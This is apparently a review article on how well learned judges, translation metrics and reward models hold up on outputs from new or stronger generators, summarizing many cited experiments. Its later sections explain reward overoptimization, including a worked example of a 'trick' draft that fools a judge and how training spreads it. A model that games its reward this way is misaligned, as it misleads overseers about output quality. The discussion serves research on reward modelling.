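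In both cases, the drop on new systems would have been misleading. The predictor with all features scored 60.4 on its own system's translations and 6.2 points lower on the two WMT16 systems, a drop twice the matched-training gap. For T5-small, the drop was 40.6 points, less than the gap of 53.1, because T5-small's BLEU scores were unusually easy to predict for a model trained on them.

This experiment is about predicting BLEU, which is a poor measure of human opinion and had only an 11% correlation with human ratings in the data that Zouhar and colleagues used. T5-small is also not an especially good translator, so the result shows that a predictor can fail on a different kind of system, but not whether it would fail on a better one.

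*BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) tested how a learned metric handles better translations than those it was trained on. The metric was trained mostly on translations that people had rated low and tested mostly on ones they had rated high, a mismatch the paper calls quality drift. Even when the mismatch was moderate, a basic version of the metric agreed with human ratings less than sentence-level BLEU did. A version first pretrained on millions of artificially altered sentences stayed ahead of BLEU except under the most extreme mismatch. BLEU is not trained, but its agreement with people also fell as the test translations got better, so part of the loss came from the test getting harder.

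### When most translators became language models

By 2024, many of the leading systems in the WMT translation contest were language models. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) compared metrics with the judgments of professional translators and other trained raters, who marked each error in a translation. Two of the metrics, BLEURT-20 and COMET-22, were trained mainly on ratings collected between 2015 and 2019, before language models were common in translation.

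The table shows system-level agreement between the metric and people, measured by soft pairwise accuracy. This compares how strongly the metric's scores and people's ratings indicate that one system is better than another. A score of 1 is perfect agreement.

| Metric | English to German | English to Spanish | Japanese to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT-20 | 0.881 | 0.695 | 0.887 |
| COMET-22 | 0.879 | 0.778 | 0.813 |
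| XCOMET, a newer trained metric | 0.905 | 0.791 | 0.890 |
| chrF, a formula | 0.750 | 0.581 | 0.767 |
| Trained metric that sees only the translation | 0.822 | 0.785 | 0.610 |

Both older metrics still worked, and they beat chrF in every language pair. But the last row is a reason for caution. That metric uses neither the source text nor a reference, so it can't measure whether a translation is correct, yet it slightly beat COMET-22 for Spanish. A metric can apparently produce a fairly good ranking from how fluent or polished the text is.

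The contest organizers had earlier published a ranking based on only two trained metrics (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs*, 2024). Leaving out ties and one very weak system, it agrees with the human ranking on 103 of 111 pairs of systems for German and 64 of 75 for Spanish. The metrics put Unbabel's Tower70B clearly first in both languages, while people put it third in German and second in Spanish. The organizers warned that the metric ranking would be biased toward any system whose developers had used such metrics in training, though this may not be why Tower70B ranked higher with the metrics.

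The metrics were much less useful for choosing between translations of the same text. For Spanish, the best metric agreed with people on 68.9% of pairs, counting agreement on ties. A metric that uses only the source text, and so gives every translation the same score, got 68.0%. Most of the Spanish translations were so good that people often scored them equally. The best metrics had a clearer advantage in the other two language pairs, with 54.2% against 42.9% for German and 56.1% against 43.5% for Chinese.

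The same thing happened with language models' translations of Galen, the ancient Greek physician. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) compared standard metrics with expert scores for two of his texts. On one text the translations were nearly all good, with an average score of 95 and a standard deviation of 4.8, and no metric correlated significantly with the expert scores. On the other, the standard deviation was 26.2, and the best metric had a correlation of 0.85 with the expert scores.

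Trained metrics did worse in 2025. In that year's contest, Lavie and colleagues measured a system-level agreement of 0.709 for COMET-22 and 0.789 for chrF, whereas COMET-22 had ranked above chrF in 2024. MetricX-25, a newer metric trained on ratings up to 2023, scored 0.711, about the same as COMET-22. One cause was that some systems had been tuned to score well on metrics. Excluding the systems likely to have been tuned this way narrowed chrF's lead over COMET-22 from 0.080 to 0.016.

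Lavie and colleagues suggest several other possible causes, including harder source texts, longer passages and a wider range of languages. The contest had grown from three language pairs to 16, and the new ones included English to Bhojpuri and English to Egyptian Arabic. They also tried a different measure of system-level agreement and got almost the same ranking of metrics, so the choice of measure wasn't the cause.

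Unfamiliar text can hurt a trained metric even when the translation systems are of a familiar kind. *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains* (Zouhar, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested metrics on biomedical translations from 2021. Trained metrics had a much smaller advantage over formulas there than on the usual WMT texts. Adding 6,000 biomedical ratings to COMET's training raised its correlation with human judgments from 0.287 to 0.328, and the first 1,000 provided more than half of the gain. Even without the added ratings, COMET was the best metric on the biomedical texts. The 2025 result may therefore have as much to do with new languages and texts as with new systems.

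It is hard to say how much better translation metrics can get, because the human raters they are compared with also disagree with each other. *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (2025) added human raters to the metric rankings from several WMT contests, and its results suggest that the best metrics may already match them. On some tasks, *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) could not detect a difference between how well language models agreed with people and how well people agreed with each other. Both kinds of agreement were often low and varied a lot with the language pair, the type of text and the rating method. A metric that matches a human rater may still be wrong about many individual translations.

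### Summaries and video

Summarization methods changed in a similar way when GPT-3 arrived. Most earlier systems had trained on large collections of news articles and their summaries, while GPT-3 could summarize from a short instruction. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, found that people strongly preferred GPT-3's summaries, but automatic metrics ranked them below the older systems' summaries. Many of these metrics measure similarity to the reference summaries in the old collections, which the older systems had learned to imitate. Metrics that don't use a reference were also unreliable.

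VideoScore, a learned metric trained mainly on clips from earlier video generators, also did worse on newer ones. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) tested it on two sets of human preferences between pairs of clips. On clips from models of the generation before OpenAI's Sora, it chose the clip people preferred about 72% of the time, excluding ties. On clips from newer generators, it scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

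The paper's own judge, VideoReward, was trained on newer generators and scored about 73% on both the old and new test sets, whereas the judge trained on older generators had trouble with the new clips. The age of the generators may not explain the whole gap, because the two judges also differ in base model and amount of training data, and the two test sets differ in prompts and raters.

### Why rankings hold up better than scores

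A metric's squared error depends partly on its average error, which doesn't affect the ranking if it is the same for every system. For example, if three systems deserve ratings of 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0, a metric that rates each of them a point too low still ranks them perfectly. But if it rates only the third a point too low, because that system was built with a new method, the best system ties with the worst at 3.0.

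In the Chinese test from 2021, the metric with the lower error was worse at ranking. Before further training, the small wav2vec metric had a squared error of 3.67, mainly because it rated the clips far too low. MOSNet, an older metric, had an error of only 0.82. But MOSNet gave most clips similar scores, and its correlation with the ratings was 0.40, compared with 0.56 for the wav2vec metric.

A new language or a new group of listeners tends to shift all systems' scores together, so rankings often hold. New systems that use existing methods also share most of their strengths and faults with the systems in the training data, so the metric's errors on them tend to be similar. But a new method can shift one system's scores without shifting the others', and the rankings may then be wrong. A metric may therefore rank new systems fairly well against each other and still be biased when it compares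 them with old ones.

Sometimes a judge penalizes a new system for a correct output. In the 2024 translation contest, most systems translated speech from an automatic transcript that contained errors, but Dubformer worked from the audio itself. For German and Spanish, the human raters checked translations against the faulty transcript, so a system could lose points for correctly translating what was said. In Spanish, where lower scores are better, Dubformer scored 2.00 on speech but no worse than 0.29 on any other kind of text. The professional human translation, also made without the faulty transcript, scored even worse on speech, at 2.42. In 2025, Kocmi and colleagues warned of the same problem with automatic metrics, which also used the transcript as the source.

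## Do judges trained on some language models' answers work on others'?

Reasoning tasks allow a cleaner test of new systems than speech or translation, because a math problem with a known answer needs no human raters. Researchers can label tens of thousands of answers from any generator and train a second judge on them, which is necessary to measure the matched-training gap. Singh and colleagues (ICLR 2026) trained 15 pairs of judges this way, with one judge in each pair trained on weak generators' answers and the other on strong generators' answers.

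The judges trained on weak generators kept most of their skill on strong ones, but the judges trained on strong generators did better on them. Other researchers have reported both successful and failed transfer. Their results often seem to conflict because they compare their judges with different baselines.

### The experiment

The weak generators were Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B. The strong ones included Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 24B. The math problems came from DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style questions. Singh and colleagues also used MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, including law, business and psychology. On MMLU-Pro, the weak generators answered 34% to 43% of questions correctly and the strong ones 56% to 69%.

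The training sets had 70,000 pairs of right and wrong answers for math and 10,000 for MMLU-Pro, and each test had 2,500 pairs.

The judges started from Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral 24B, except on MMLU-Pro, which used only the last two. No judge was trained on answers from its own base model, because models may judge their own answers differently.

The judges learned from GPT-4o's judgments by imitation (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), by preference training (direct preference optimization, or DPO), or by both at once.

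### One judge in detail

The table shows consistent accuracy for the Mistral 24B judge with preference training, on math questions that weren't in its training data.

| | Weak generators' answers | Strong generators' answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not trained as a judge | 40.75 | 38.03 | −2.72 |
| Trained on weak generators | 68.56 | 65.36 | −3.20 |
| Trained on strong generators | 66.30 | 69.73 | +3.43 |

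Training a judge on weak models' answers raised its accuracy by 27.8 points on answers from weak models and 27.3 points on answers from strong models, so nearly all of the gain carried over. The trained judge was 3.2 points less accurate on the strong models' answers, mostly because those answers are harder to judge, since the untrained model's accuracy fell almost as much.

The weak answers had taught most of the skill, but the matched-training gap of 4.4 points means that the strong answers taught something more.

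The bottom row also shows that familiarity with the type of answer affects accuracy. Mistral judged strong answers less accurately than weak ones before training, but more accurately after training on strong answers. The test pairs were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the reversal.

### The other judges

The next table lists all nine math judges. The last column shows the change in accuracy on weak answers when the judge trained on strong generators replaces the one trained on weak generators.

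| Base model and recipe | Drop on strong answers | Same drop without training | Matched-training gap | Change on weak answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, imitation | −4.2 | −3.0 | +0.3 | −1.9 |
| Llama 8B, preference | −5.5 | −3.0 | +7.0 | +0.2 |
| Llama 8B, both | −3.2 | −3.0 | +4.0 | −0.9 |
| Ministral 8B, imitation | −4.0 | −4.7 | +2.0 | −3.3 |
| Ministral 8B, preference | −1.6 | −4.7 | +4.3 | +0.7 |
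| Ministral 8B, both | −3.5 | −4.7 | +7.6 | +2.1 |
| Mistral 24B, imitation | −0.9 | −2.7 | +1.1 | −1.6 |
| Mistral 24B, preference | −3.2 | −2.7 | +4.4 | −2.3 |
| Mistral 24B, both | −6.2 | −2.7 | +5.9 | −2.9 |

Every judge trained on weak generators' answers did worse on strong generators' answers, by 3.6 points on average. The untrained models also did worse, by 3.5 points on average, and four of the nine trained judges lost less than their own base model did. On this evidence, the drop is mostly because strong generators' answers are harder to judge. Individual results are less certain because, with 2,500 pairs in each test, a drop of less than about three points could be chance.

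The matched-training gap averages 4.1 points and is positive in every row. Preference training, alone or combined with imitation, gives much larger gaps than imitation alone. This may be because GPT-4o's correct judgments look similar regardless of which generator wrote the answers, so a judge that imitates them learns a way of checking that depends little on the generator.

When tested on strong generators' answers, eight of the nine judges improved 76% to 98% as much from training on weak generators' answers as from training on strong generators' answers. The exception was Llama 8B with preference training, at 47%.

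The paper's text reports that Mistral 24B gained 7.6 points from retraining with the preference recipe, but its results table lists a gain of 4.4 points. The 7.6-point gain belongs to Ministral 8B with both recipes. The discrepancy matters because the text also concludes that larger judges gain more from new data under preference-based training. On math, however, the largest gains went to 8B judges, Llama 8B with preference training alone and Ministral 8B with the combined recipe.

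Part of the gap may come from strong answers being better training material, perhaps because their errors are subtler, rather than from matching between training and test answers. Switching Ministral 8B with both recipes to strong training data improved its accuracy by 7.6 points on strong answers and by 2.1 points on weak ones. In most other rows, accuracy on weak answers fell, so the benefit was limited to answers from strong generators.

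Developers who can keep only one judge should choose the one trained on newer, stronger generators. On average, switching to it gains 4.1 points on strong answers and loses 1.1 on weak ones. The paper's abstract reports that judges with preference training consistently improved on old answers, but Mistral 24B lost 2.3 points.

On MMLU-Pro, the effects were smaller. The six judges trained on weak generators lost between 0.1 and 1.8 points on strong answers, while the two untrained models lost 1.3 and 1.4. None of these drops is clearly larger than chance would produce. The matched-training gaps ran from 1.3 to 4.4 points. In four of the six cases, the judge trained on strong generators was also better on weak answers, which again suggests that strong generators' answers are better training material.

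Singh and colleagues think the effects are smaller because MMLU-Pro depends more on knowledge and less on long reasoning. But the MMLU-Pro training sets were also a seventh of the size, and a judge that learns less from its training data has less accuracy to lose when the generators change.

New questions hurt the judges' performance at least as much as new generators did. The nine math judges trained on weak generators' answers scored 4.6 points lower on those generators' answers to new questions than on their answers to questions from the training data. The untrained models scored only 0.7 points lower, so the new questions were hardly more difficult. The judges had apparently learned something about particular training questions, such as the correct answers.

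None of the generators solved more than half of the math problems. Current systems solve far more, and their few remaining errors may be of a different kind, so these gaps are at best a rough guide to how well a judge trained today would work on next year's models.

### Updating an old judge

A developer can train an existing judge a little more on new answers instead of training a new one from scratch. Singh and colleagues tried this with preference training on math. They took judges trained for three passes over the weak generators' answers, then trained them for one pass over the strong generators' answers. The extra pass took about 1,000 training steps, compared with 2,800 for a new judge.

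They tried two settings of β, a training parameter that keeps the model closer to its starting point when set higher. The table shows accuracy on strong generators' answers to new questions.

| | Old judge | Cautious update (β = 1.0) | Bolder update (β = 0.1) | New judge from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 33.9 | 37.2 | 38.4 | 40.9 |
| Ministral 8B | 54.9 | 54.8 | 53.1 | 59.2 |
| Mistral 24B | 65.4 | 66.1 | 62.4 | 69.7 |

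The cautious update improved the Llama judge by 3.3 points but barely changed the other two. All three updated judges still scored 3.7 to 4.3 points below a judge trained from scratch. The paper concludes that an update largely removes the benefit of retraining from scratch, but these figures contradict that.

The bolder update made Ministral and Mistral worse judges. Yet on questions from the training data, it improved Ministral's accuracy on strong answers from 55.6% to 60.4%. The weak and strong training sets covered the same questions, so the update trained the judge on each question for a fourth time. It probably learned more about those questions and less about how to judge new answers.

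An update with fresh questions might therefore work better. The experiment also doesn't show whether a longer cautious update would have matched a new judge.

The cautious update mostly preserved accuracy on weak answers, which rose by 0.7 points for Llama and fell by 1.1 for Ministral and 1.7 for Mistral.

### Verifiers that worked on new generators

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reported successful transfer in an earlier paper, *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*. They trained process reward models without human labels for the steps. They had a language model finish each partial solution many times, then labeled the partial solution with the share of attempts that reached the right answer. If 24 of 32 attempts succeed, the label is 0.75. The process reward model learns to predict this label from the partial solution.

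The verifiers were trained on solutions from PaLM 2-S, a small Google model, then used to pick one of many solutions from the larger PaLM 2-L or from GPT-3.5. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, takes the most common final answer and needs no judge.

| Generator | One solution, no selection | Majority voting | Process reward model trained on PaLM 2-S |
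|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 61.6 | 78.7 | 90.5 |
| PaLM 2-L | 80.7 | 89.4 | 92.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.5 | 86.2 | 89.1 |

The verifier beat majority voting for both new generators, and Wang and colleagues concluded that it hadn't learned anything too specific to PaLM 2-S. But its advantage was smaller for the new generators. Compared with majority voting, it cut errors by 55% for PaLM 2-S, 30% for PaLM 2-L and 21% for GPT-3.5. The verifier may be less accurate on solutions from generators it wasn't trained on, or the problems that stronger generators still get wrong may be harder for any verifier. The comparison doesn't include a verifier trained on the new generators' solutions, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

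On short Python programs, the best version of the verifier helped PaLM 2-L about as much as PaLM 2-S, but helped GPT-3.5 much less. It raised accuracy from 41.7% to 57.8% for PaLM 2-S, from 42.4% to 57.4% for PaLM 2-L, and from 66.2% to 68.2% for GPT-3.5. If GPT-3.5's programs for a given task tended to be all correct or all incorrect, even a perfect verifier would rarely have had both kinds to choose between.

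Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, also tested judges on a stronger generator. They trained three process reward models, which differed only in how the step labels were computed, on solutions from DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct. They then applied these models to solutions from OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, which on its own solved 66.2% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of competition problems. With 16 candidate solutions per problem, the reward models raised this to between 69.3% and 70.5%.

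When the number of candidates per problem rose to 64, the best reward model stayed at 70.4% and the other two fell to 68.3% and 68.8%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to using a weak judge on a strong generator. But they saw little improvement beyond four candidates even when the DeepSeek-trained judges graded DeepSeek's own solutions. A judge with only 1 billion parameters also stopped improving at 16 candidates when grading answers from the generator that supplied its training data. So the plateau isn't in itself a sign that the generator was missing from the judge's training data.

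A judge can also be ordinary computer code. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *AutoPyVerifier*, gave a language model examples of GPT-4.1's outputs, labeled right or wrong, and had it write a few short Python checks. A check might test whether an answer has the required format or whether its numbers are consistent. The system then revised the checks over 20 rounds to match the labels better. Each final set had at most six checks.

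Pezeshkpour and Hruschka then applied the checks, unchanged, to outputs from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They had used five language models to write one set of checks each, and the table shows the average F1 score across the five sets. Missed cases and false alarms both lower F1, and a perfect score is 100.

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1's outputs | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition math) | 68 | 74 |
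| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 58 | 58 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 55 | 53 |
| ComplexFuncBench (calling software functions) | 77 | 55 |

The checks still worked well on three of the four benchmarks when a new generator, Gemini, wrote the answers. However, Gemini answered the same questions that the system had used to develop the checks, which may have inflated the scores.

The failure on ComplexFuncBench is also uncertain. Two of the five final sets and four of the five first drafts scored exactly 49.7 on Gemini's outputs. If F1 is averaged over right and wrong outputs, which fits the paper's other figures, giving every output the same verdict would score 49.7 when that verdict is right for about 99% of them. The failure could then depend on one or two outputs.

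### Process reward models that failed

In the successful cases, the generator usually wrote complete solutions and the judge chose among them. A process reward model can also steer the generator as it writes. In beam search, the generator writes several possible next steps, the judge keeps the ones it scores highest, and the generator continues from those. An error by the judge can then misdirect the whole solution.

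*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested seven process reward models in this role. The table shows the results of using them to guide Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500.

| Process reward model | Generators behind its training data | Base model | Result of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B | Poor, even below majority voting |
| RLHFlow (two versions) | Mistral 7B or DeepSeek-Math 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Poor, even below majority voting |
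| Skywork (two sizes) | Llama 2 and Qwen2-Math | Qwen2.5-Math | Improved with more computation |
| Qwen2.5-Math (two sizes) | Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math | Qwen2.5-Math | Improved with more computation |

Liu and colleagues conclude that process reward models have trouble with generators that aren't in their training data. The table only partly supports this. None of the seven reward models had been trained on Llama 3.1's solutions, yet four worked well on them, so the generator's absence from the training data can't alone explain why the other three failed.

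The four successful judges share a base model family, Qwen2.5-Math, which had extra training in mathematics. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the base model may matter. They also found that search worked better with reward models that were better at finding wrong steps in general. Some of the failures may therefore come from weak judges that might have done badly on any generator. Being built from the same Llama model whose work they were judging did not help the RLHFlow models.

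One case does suggest that the training data affects a judge's scores. The RLHFlow model trained on Mistral's solutions gave high scores to short, wrong solutions by Llama, while the version trained on DeepSeek's solutions led to longer, correct ones. The Mistral solutions used for training averaged 237 tokens (word pieces), compared with 333 for DeepSeek's. The first judge may have learned to favor short solutions, but one example isn't enough to confirm this.

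For the three weaker reward models, choosing among complete solutions usually worked better than search. So the same judge can be useful for picking a final answer but harmful when it has to approve every step.

Reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering and often go back to check earlier steps, are harder to judge. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested process reward models with seven language models. The reward models improved the results of ordinary math models, but they didn't improve those of reasoning models and sometimes made them worse.

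To find out why, Dontsov and colleagues examined Qwen2.5-Math-PRM with sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's internal activity into individual features. Of the reasoning features they analysed, 80% responded to formatting, such as spaces and punctuation, rather than mathematical content. A judge that relies on formatting could easily misjudge answers written in a new style. But a feature can respond to formatting without affecting the score much, so this evidence is only suggestive.

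The Qwen2.5-Math reward models worked well on solutions from Llama 3.1 8B, which look like ordinary worked answers. Judges seem to have more trouble with a new kind of generator than with a new model that resembles the ones they were trained on, as the translation quality predictor's failure on T5-small also suggests.

Liu and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on MATH-500 and AIME when it could use extra computation and a reward model. But o1 answered without that extra search, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the smaller model's gain came from the reward model and how much majority voting would have produced.

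### When the correct score changes

A process reward model can score a new generator's partial solutions wrongly even if it learned its training data perfectly. The label for a partial solution is the probability that a particular generator will finish it correctly. A better generator is more likely to finish correctly, so the same partial solution should get a higher score.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate the two sources of error. Let r be the judge's score for a partial solution, q_old the success rate of the generator that supplied the training labels, and q_new the success rate of the generator now in use. Then

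r − q_new = (r − q_old) + (q_old − q_new)

The first bracket is the judge's own error, and the second is the effect of changing the generator. Suppose the old generator correctly finishes a half-done geometry proof 14 times out of 16 (0.875), and a weaker generator does so 6 times out of 16 (0.375). If the judge scores the half-done proof 0.90, its total error on the weaker generator is 0.525. Only 0.025 of that is the judge's own error, so more training on the old labels would barely help.

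To look for this effect, Qiao and colleagues trained a process reward model on math problems with images. They then had a much smaller model, InternVL2.5-2B, finish each partial solution 16 times. The reward model's scores were too high on average on both a familiar dataset and a new one, and the bias was larger on the new one.

The bias should go the other way with a stronger generator. A judge trained on a weak generator gives low scores to steps from which that generator rarely reached the answer, even if a stronger one could easily continue from there. Zhang and colleagues give this as a reason why their judges helped stronger generators less.

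The judge can choose the wrong solution if its scores are too low by different amounts for different approaches. An equal shift in all scores would not change its choice. Suppose one approach to a problem leads quickly to a difficult integral, and another takes a long series of easy steps. The weak generator succeeds 10% of the time with the integral and 60% with the easy steps, while the strong one succeeds 90% and 80% of the time. A judge that has learned the weak generator's success rates will favor the easy steps, even though the strong generator succeeds more often with the integral.

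This problem disappears once a solution is complete, because its answer is right or wrong whichever model wrote it. The correct score for the last step is therefore the same for every generator. This may be one reason why the weaker reward models in Liu and colleagues' experiments did better at choosing among finished solutions than at guiding search.

Qiao and colleagues propose a correction called BayesianPRM. It computes several scores for each step, gives more weight to those that seem more reliable, and then favors the lower ones. On average across four benchmarks, the gap between predicted and actual success rates fell from 0.257 to 0.186. Accuracy when choosing among 16 solutions rose from 55.0% to 56.5%.

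These tests used solutions from only one generator, InternVL3-8B, so they don't show how well the method handles a change of generator. Leaning towards lower scores also makes sense only if the new generator is weaker than the old one. New systems are usually stronger, so the correction would tend to make their scores less accurate.

### Better than what?

Zhang and colleagues reported that their judges helped a new generator, but Liu and colleagues reported that the RLHFlow judges failed on one. The two sets of judges were very similar, since both started from Llama 3.1 8B and learned from solutions by the same two models, a Mistral 7B trained on extra math data and DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct.

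Zhang and colleagues had the judge choose among complete solutions and compared the result with a single unaided attempt. Liu and colleagues also had it guide search, and compared the result with majority voting. Majority voting alone often gains 3 to 4 points over a single attempt, so a judge that gains that much may be no better.

Qiao and colleagues used an ordinary process reward model as a baseline. Averaged over the four benchmarks, it scored 55.0%, compared with 51.8% for one attempt by the generator and 54.3% for majority voting. The reward model's gain therefore depends heavily on the comparison, since it is 3.2 points over a single attempt but 0.7 over majority voting. On two of the four benchmarks, it did worse than majority voting.

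A third standard is a judge trained on the new generator's answers. The Mistral 24B judge trained on weak generators' answers scores 4.4 points lower than that, but 27 points higher than an untrained model. It would be fair to call this either successful transfer or a failure to generalize, but a user needs to know both figures.

Someone deciding whether to use an existing judge on a new generator's answers should compare it with the best method that needs no judge, such as majority voting. To decide whether to pay for new labels, they should compare the existing judge with one trained on that generator's answers.

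Passing one of these tests doesn't guarantee passing the other. Wang and colleagues trained a verifier on PaLM 2-L's own solutions to harder math problems, but it still did worse than majority voting. They suspect that the verifier, the smaller PaLM 2-S, wasn't capable enough. Conversely, the Skywork reward models were useful for guiding Llama 3.1 even though they hadn't learned from its solutions.

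Of these experiments, only the one by Singh and colleagues directly compares judges trained on the old generator's answers with judges trained on the new one's. Wang and colleagues' verifier reached 92.6% on PaLM 2-L's solutions to grade-school problems, but a verifier trained on those solutions might have reached 93%, in which case new labels would have helped little, or 96%, in which case they would have helped much more.

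## What happens when the new system was trained to please the judge?

In most of the experiments so far, developers built the new generators without using the judge that later scored them. But people also use judges to choose among a generator's drafts and to train the generator. Both methods select for high scores, so they tend to favor outputs that the judge overrates.

### Choosing the best of N

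In best-of-N selection, the generator writes N drafts and the judge keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the drafts' true quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's score is the true quality plus a random error with the same distribution. The errors average zero over all drafts, but the winning draft has an unusually high score. Quality and error contribute equally to that score, so on average half of it is error.

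The last two columns of the table add a trick, found in one draft in 1,000, that makes the judge give a score of 8 to a draft whose true quality is −3.

| Drafts (N) | Winner's score, random errors only | Winner's true quality | Winner's score, with the trick | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
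| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 6.7 | −1.1 |

If the judge's errors are purely random, selection still helps, because the highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts is much better than an average one. But the scores can rank systems in the wrong order. A rival that writes one draft per request, with an average true quality of 2, gets an average score of 2. It would rank below this generator with best-of-16 selection, which scores 2.5 but has a true quality of 1.2.

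When some drafts use the trick, choosing the highest-scoring draft from a larger pool eventually makes the output worse, an effect called overoptimization. A trick draft wins about 10% of the time in a pool of 100 drafts and 63% of the time in a pool of 1,000. As the pool grows, the winner's score keeps rising while its true quality falls below that of an unselected draft.

The trick would barely affect the judge's score on an ordinary accuracy test. A test set of 2,500 pairs would contain about five such drafts, and misjudging all five would lower the judge's accuracy by 0.2 points.

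Training can do more damage than selection because it changes what the generator writes. If the trick earns a high reward, training soon makes it more common than one draft in 1,000.

### From Atari to language models

Failures of the frozen reward model for Atari games that Leike and colleagues described in 2018 were easy to diagnose because the games have a built-in score. Chat replies and summaries have no such score, so measuring the decline in quality would require people to rate a policy's outputs throughout its training.

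In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided the cost of human ratings by using a large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people. The gold model labels the training data for a smaller judge, the smaller judge trains the policy, and the gold model scores the result. Typically, the smaller judge's score keeps rising while the gold score levels off and then falls.

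Most later experiments use the same design, which makes them cheap and repeatable. However, they use another learned judge to measure true quality, and that judge can have its own faults.

The standard protection is a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind the judge was trained on, but it also limits how much the policy can improve.

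### Why more of the same data doesn't help

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains overoptimization as covariate shift under a misspecified model. Covariate shift means the inputs change while the right verdict on each input stays the same. A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters would match people's preferences on every input.

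Suppose people prefer longer summaries up to 100 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model can only fit a straight line relating length to quality. The starting policy writes 40 to 80 words, so the best-fitting line slopes upward. The policy then learns to write more. At around 120 words the best-fitting line would slope downward, but the reward model still rewards length. More ratings of short summaries would only make its estimate of the upward slope more precise.

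In general, let θ° be the parameters that fit people's preferences best on the starting policy's outputs, and θ* those that fit best on the current policy's outputs. If L is the average loss on the current policy's outputs, then

L(θ°) ≥ L(θ*)

This follows from the definition of θ*. With a misspecified model, the two sides usually differ once the policy changes, even with unlimited training data. A model flexible enough to match people everywhere wouldn't have this problem, provided the starting policy sometimes wrote every kind of response.

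Ackermann and colleagues' remedy is to retrain the reward model on the old labels, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. The weight of a pair is

w = [π_now(y+ | x) × π_now(y− | x)] / [π_start(y+ | x) × π_start(y− | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that a policy writes response y to prompt x. If the current policy is three times as likely to write the preferred response as the starting policy, and half as likely to write the rejected one, the pair gets a weight of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. In the summary example, the few old summaries of more than 100 words would get large weights, and the line would start to tilt downward.

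The reward model was retrained after every 100,000 training samples, and the KL penalty measured distance from the latest policy instead of the starting one. The table shows the percentage of cases in which a gold reward model scored the policy's output higher than a reference response.

| Policy and task | Standard training | With the correction, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9 | 73.6 |
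| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3 | 75.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5 | 89.6 |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1 | 69.5 |

The gains are large for summaries and small for chat. The first row averages three runs, and the others are single runs.

But most of the gain may come from moving the penalty's reference point rather than from the reweighting. In a separate run with Pythia 1B, standard training scored 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Moving the reference point while keeping the original reward model scored 67.5%, about two thirds of the gain. That leaves 4.2 points for the reweighting, but each score comes from a single run, and the methods' results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2 to 3 points.

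The weights were also nearly equal in practice. A raw weight is the product of one ratio per token, so it can become extreme for long texts. If each of 50 tokens is 10% more likely under the new policy, the raw weight is about 117. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. A power of 0.03 did no better in their tests.

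The theory gives good reason to expect judges to fail on a changed policy, but the experiments are weaker evidence that reweighting repairs them. The success of the moved penalty suggests that the usual penalty was holding the policy back while the original judge was still useful. Weakening the usual penalty also helped, but less than the full method did.

The method also requires the starting model's probabilities for every labeled response, which developers often lack for preference data collected from other companies' models. Other methods adapt the reward model using the current policy's unlabeled outputs.

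### Does accuracy predict success in training?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark of fixed responses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this method works. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts. Most have one good response and three bad ones, and the reward model has to score the good one highest.

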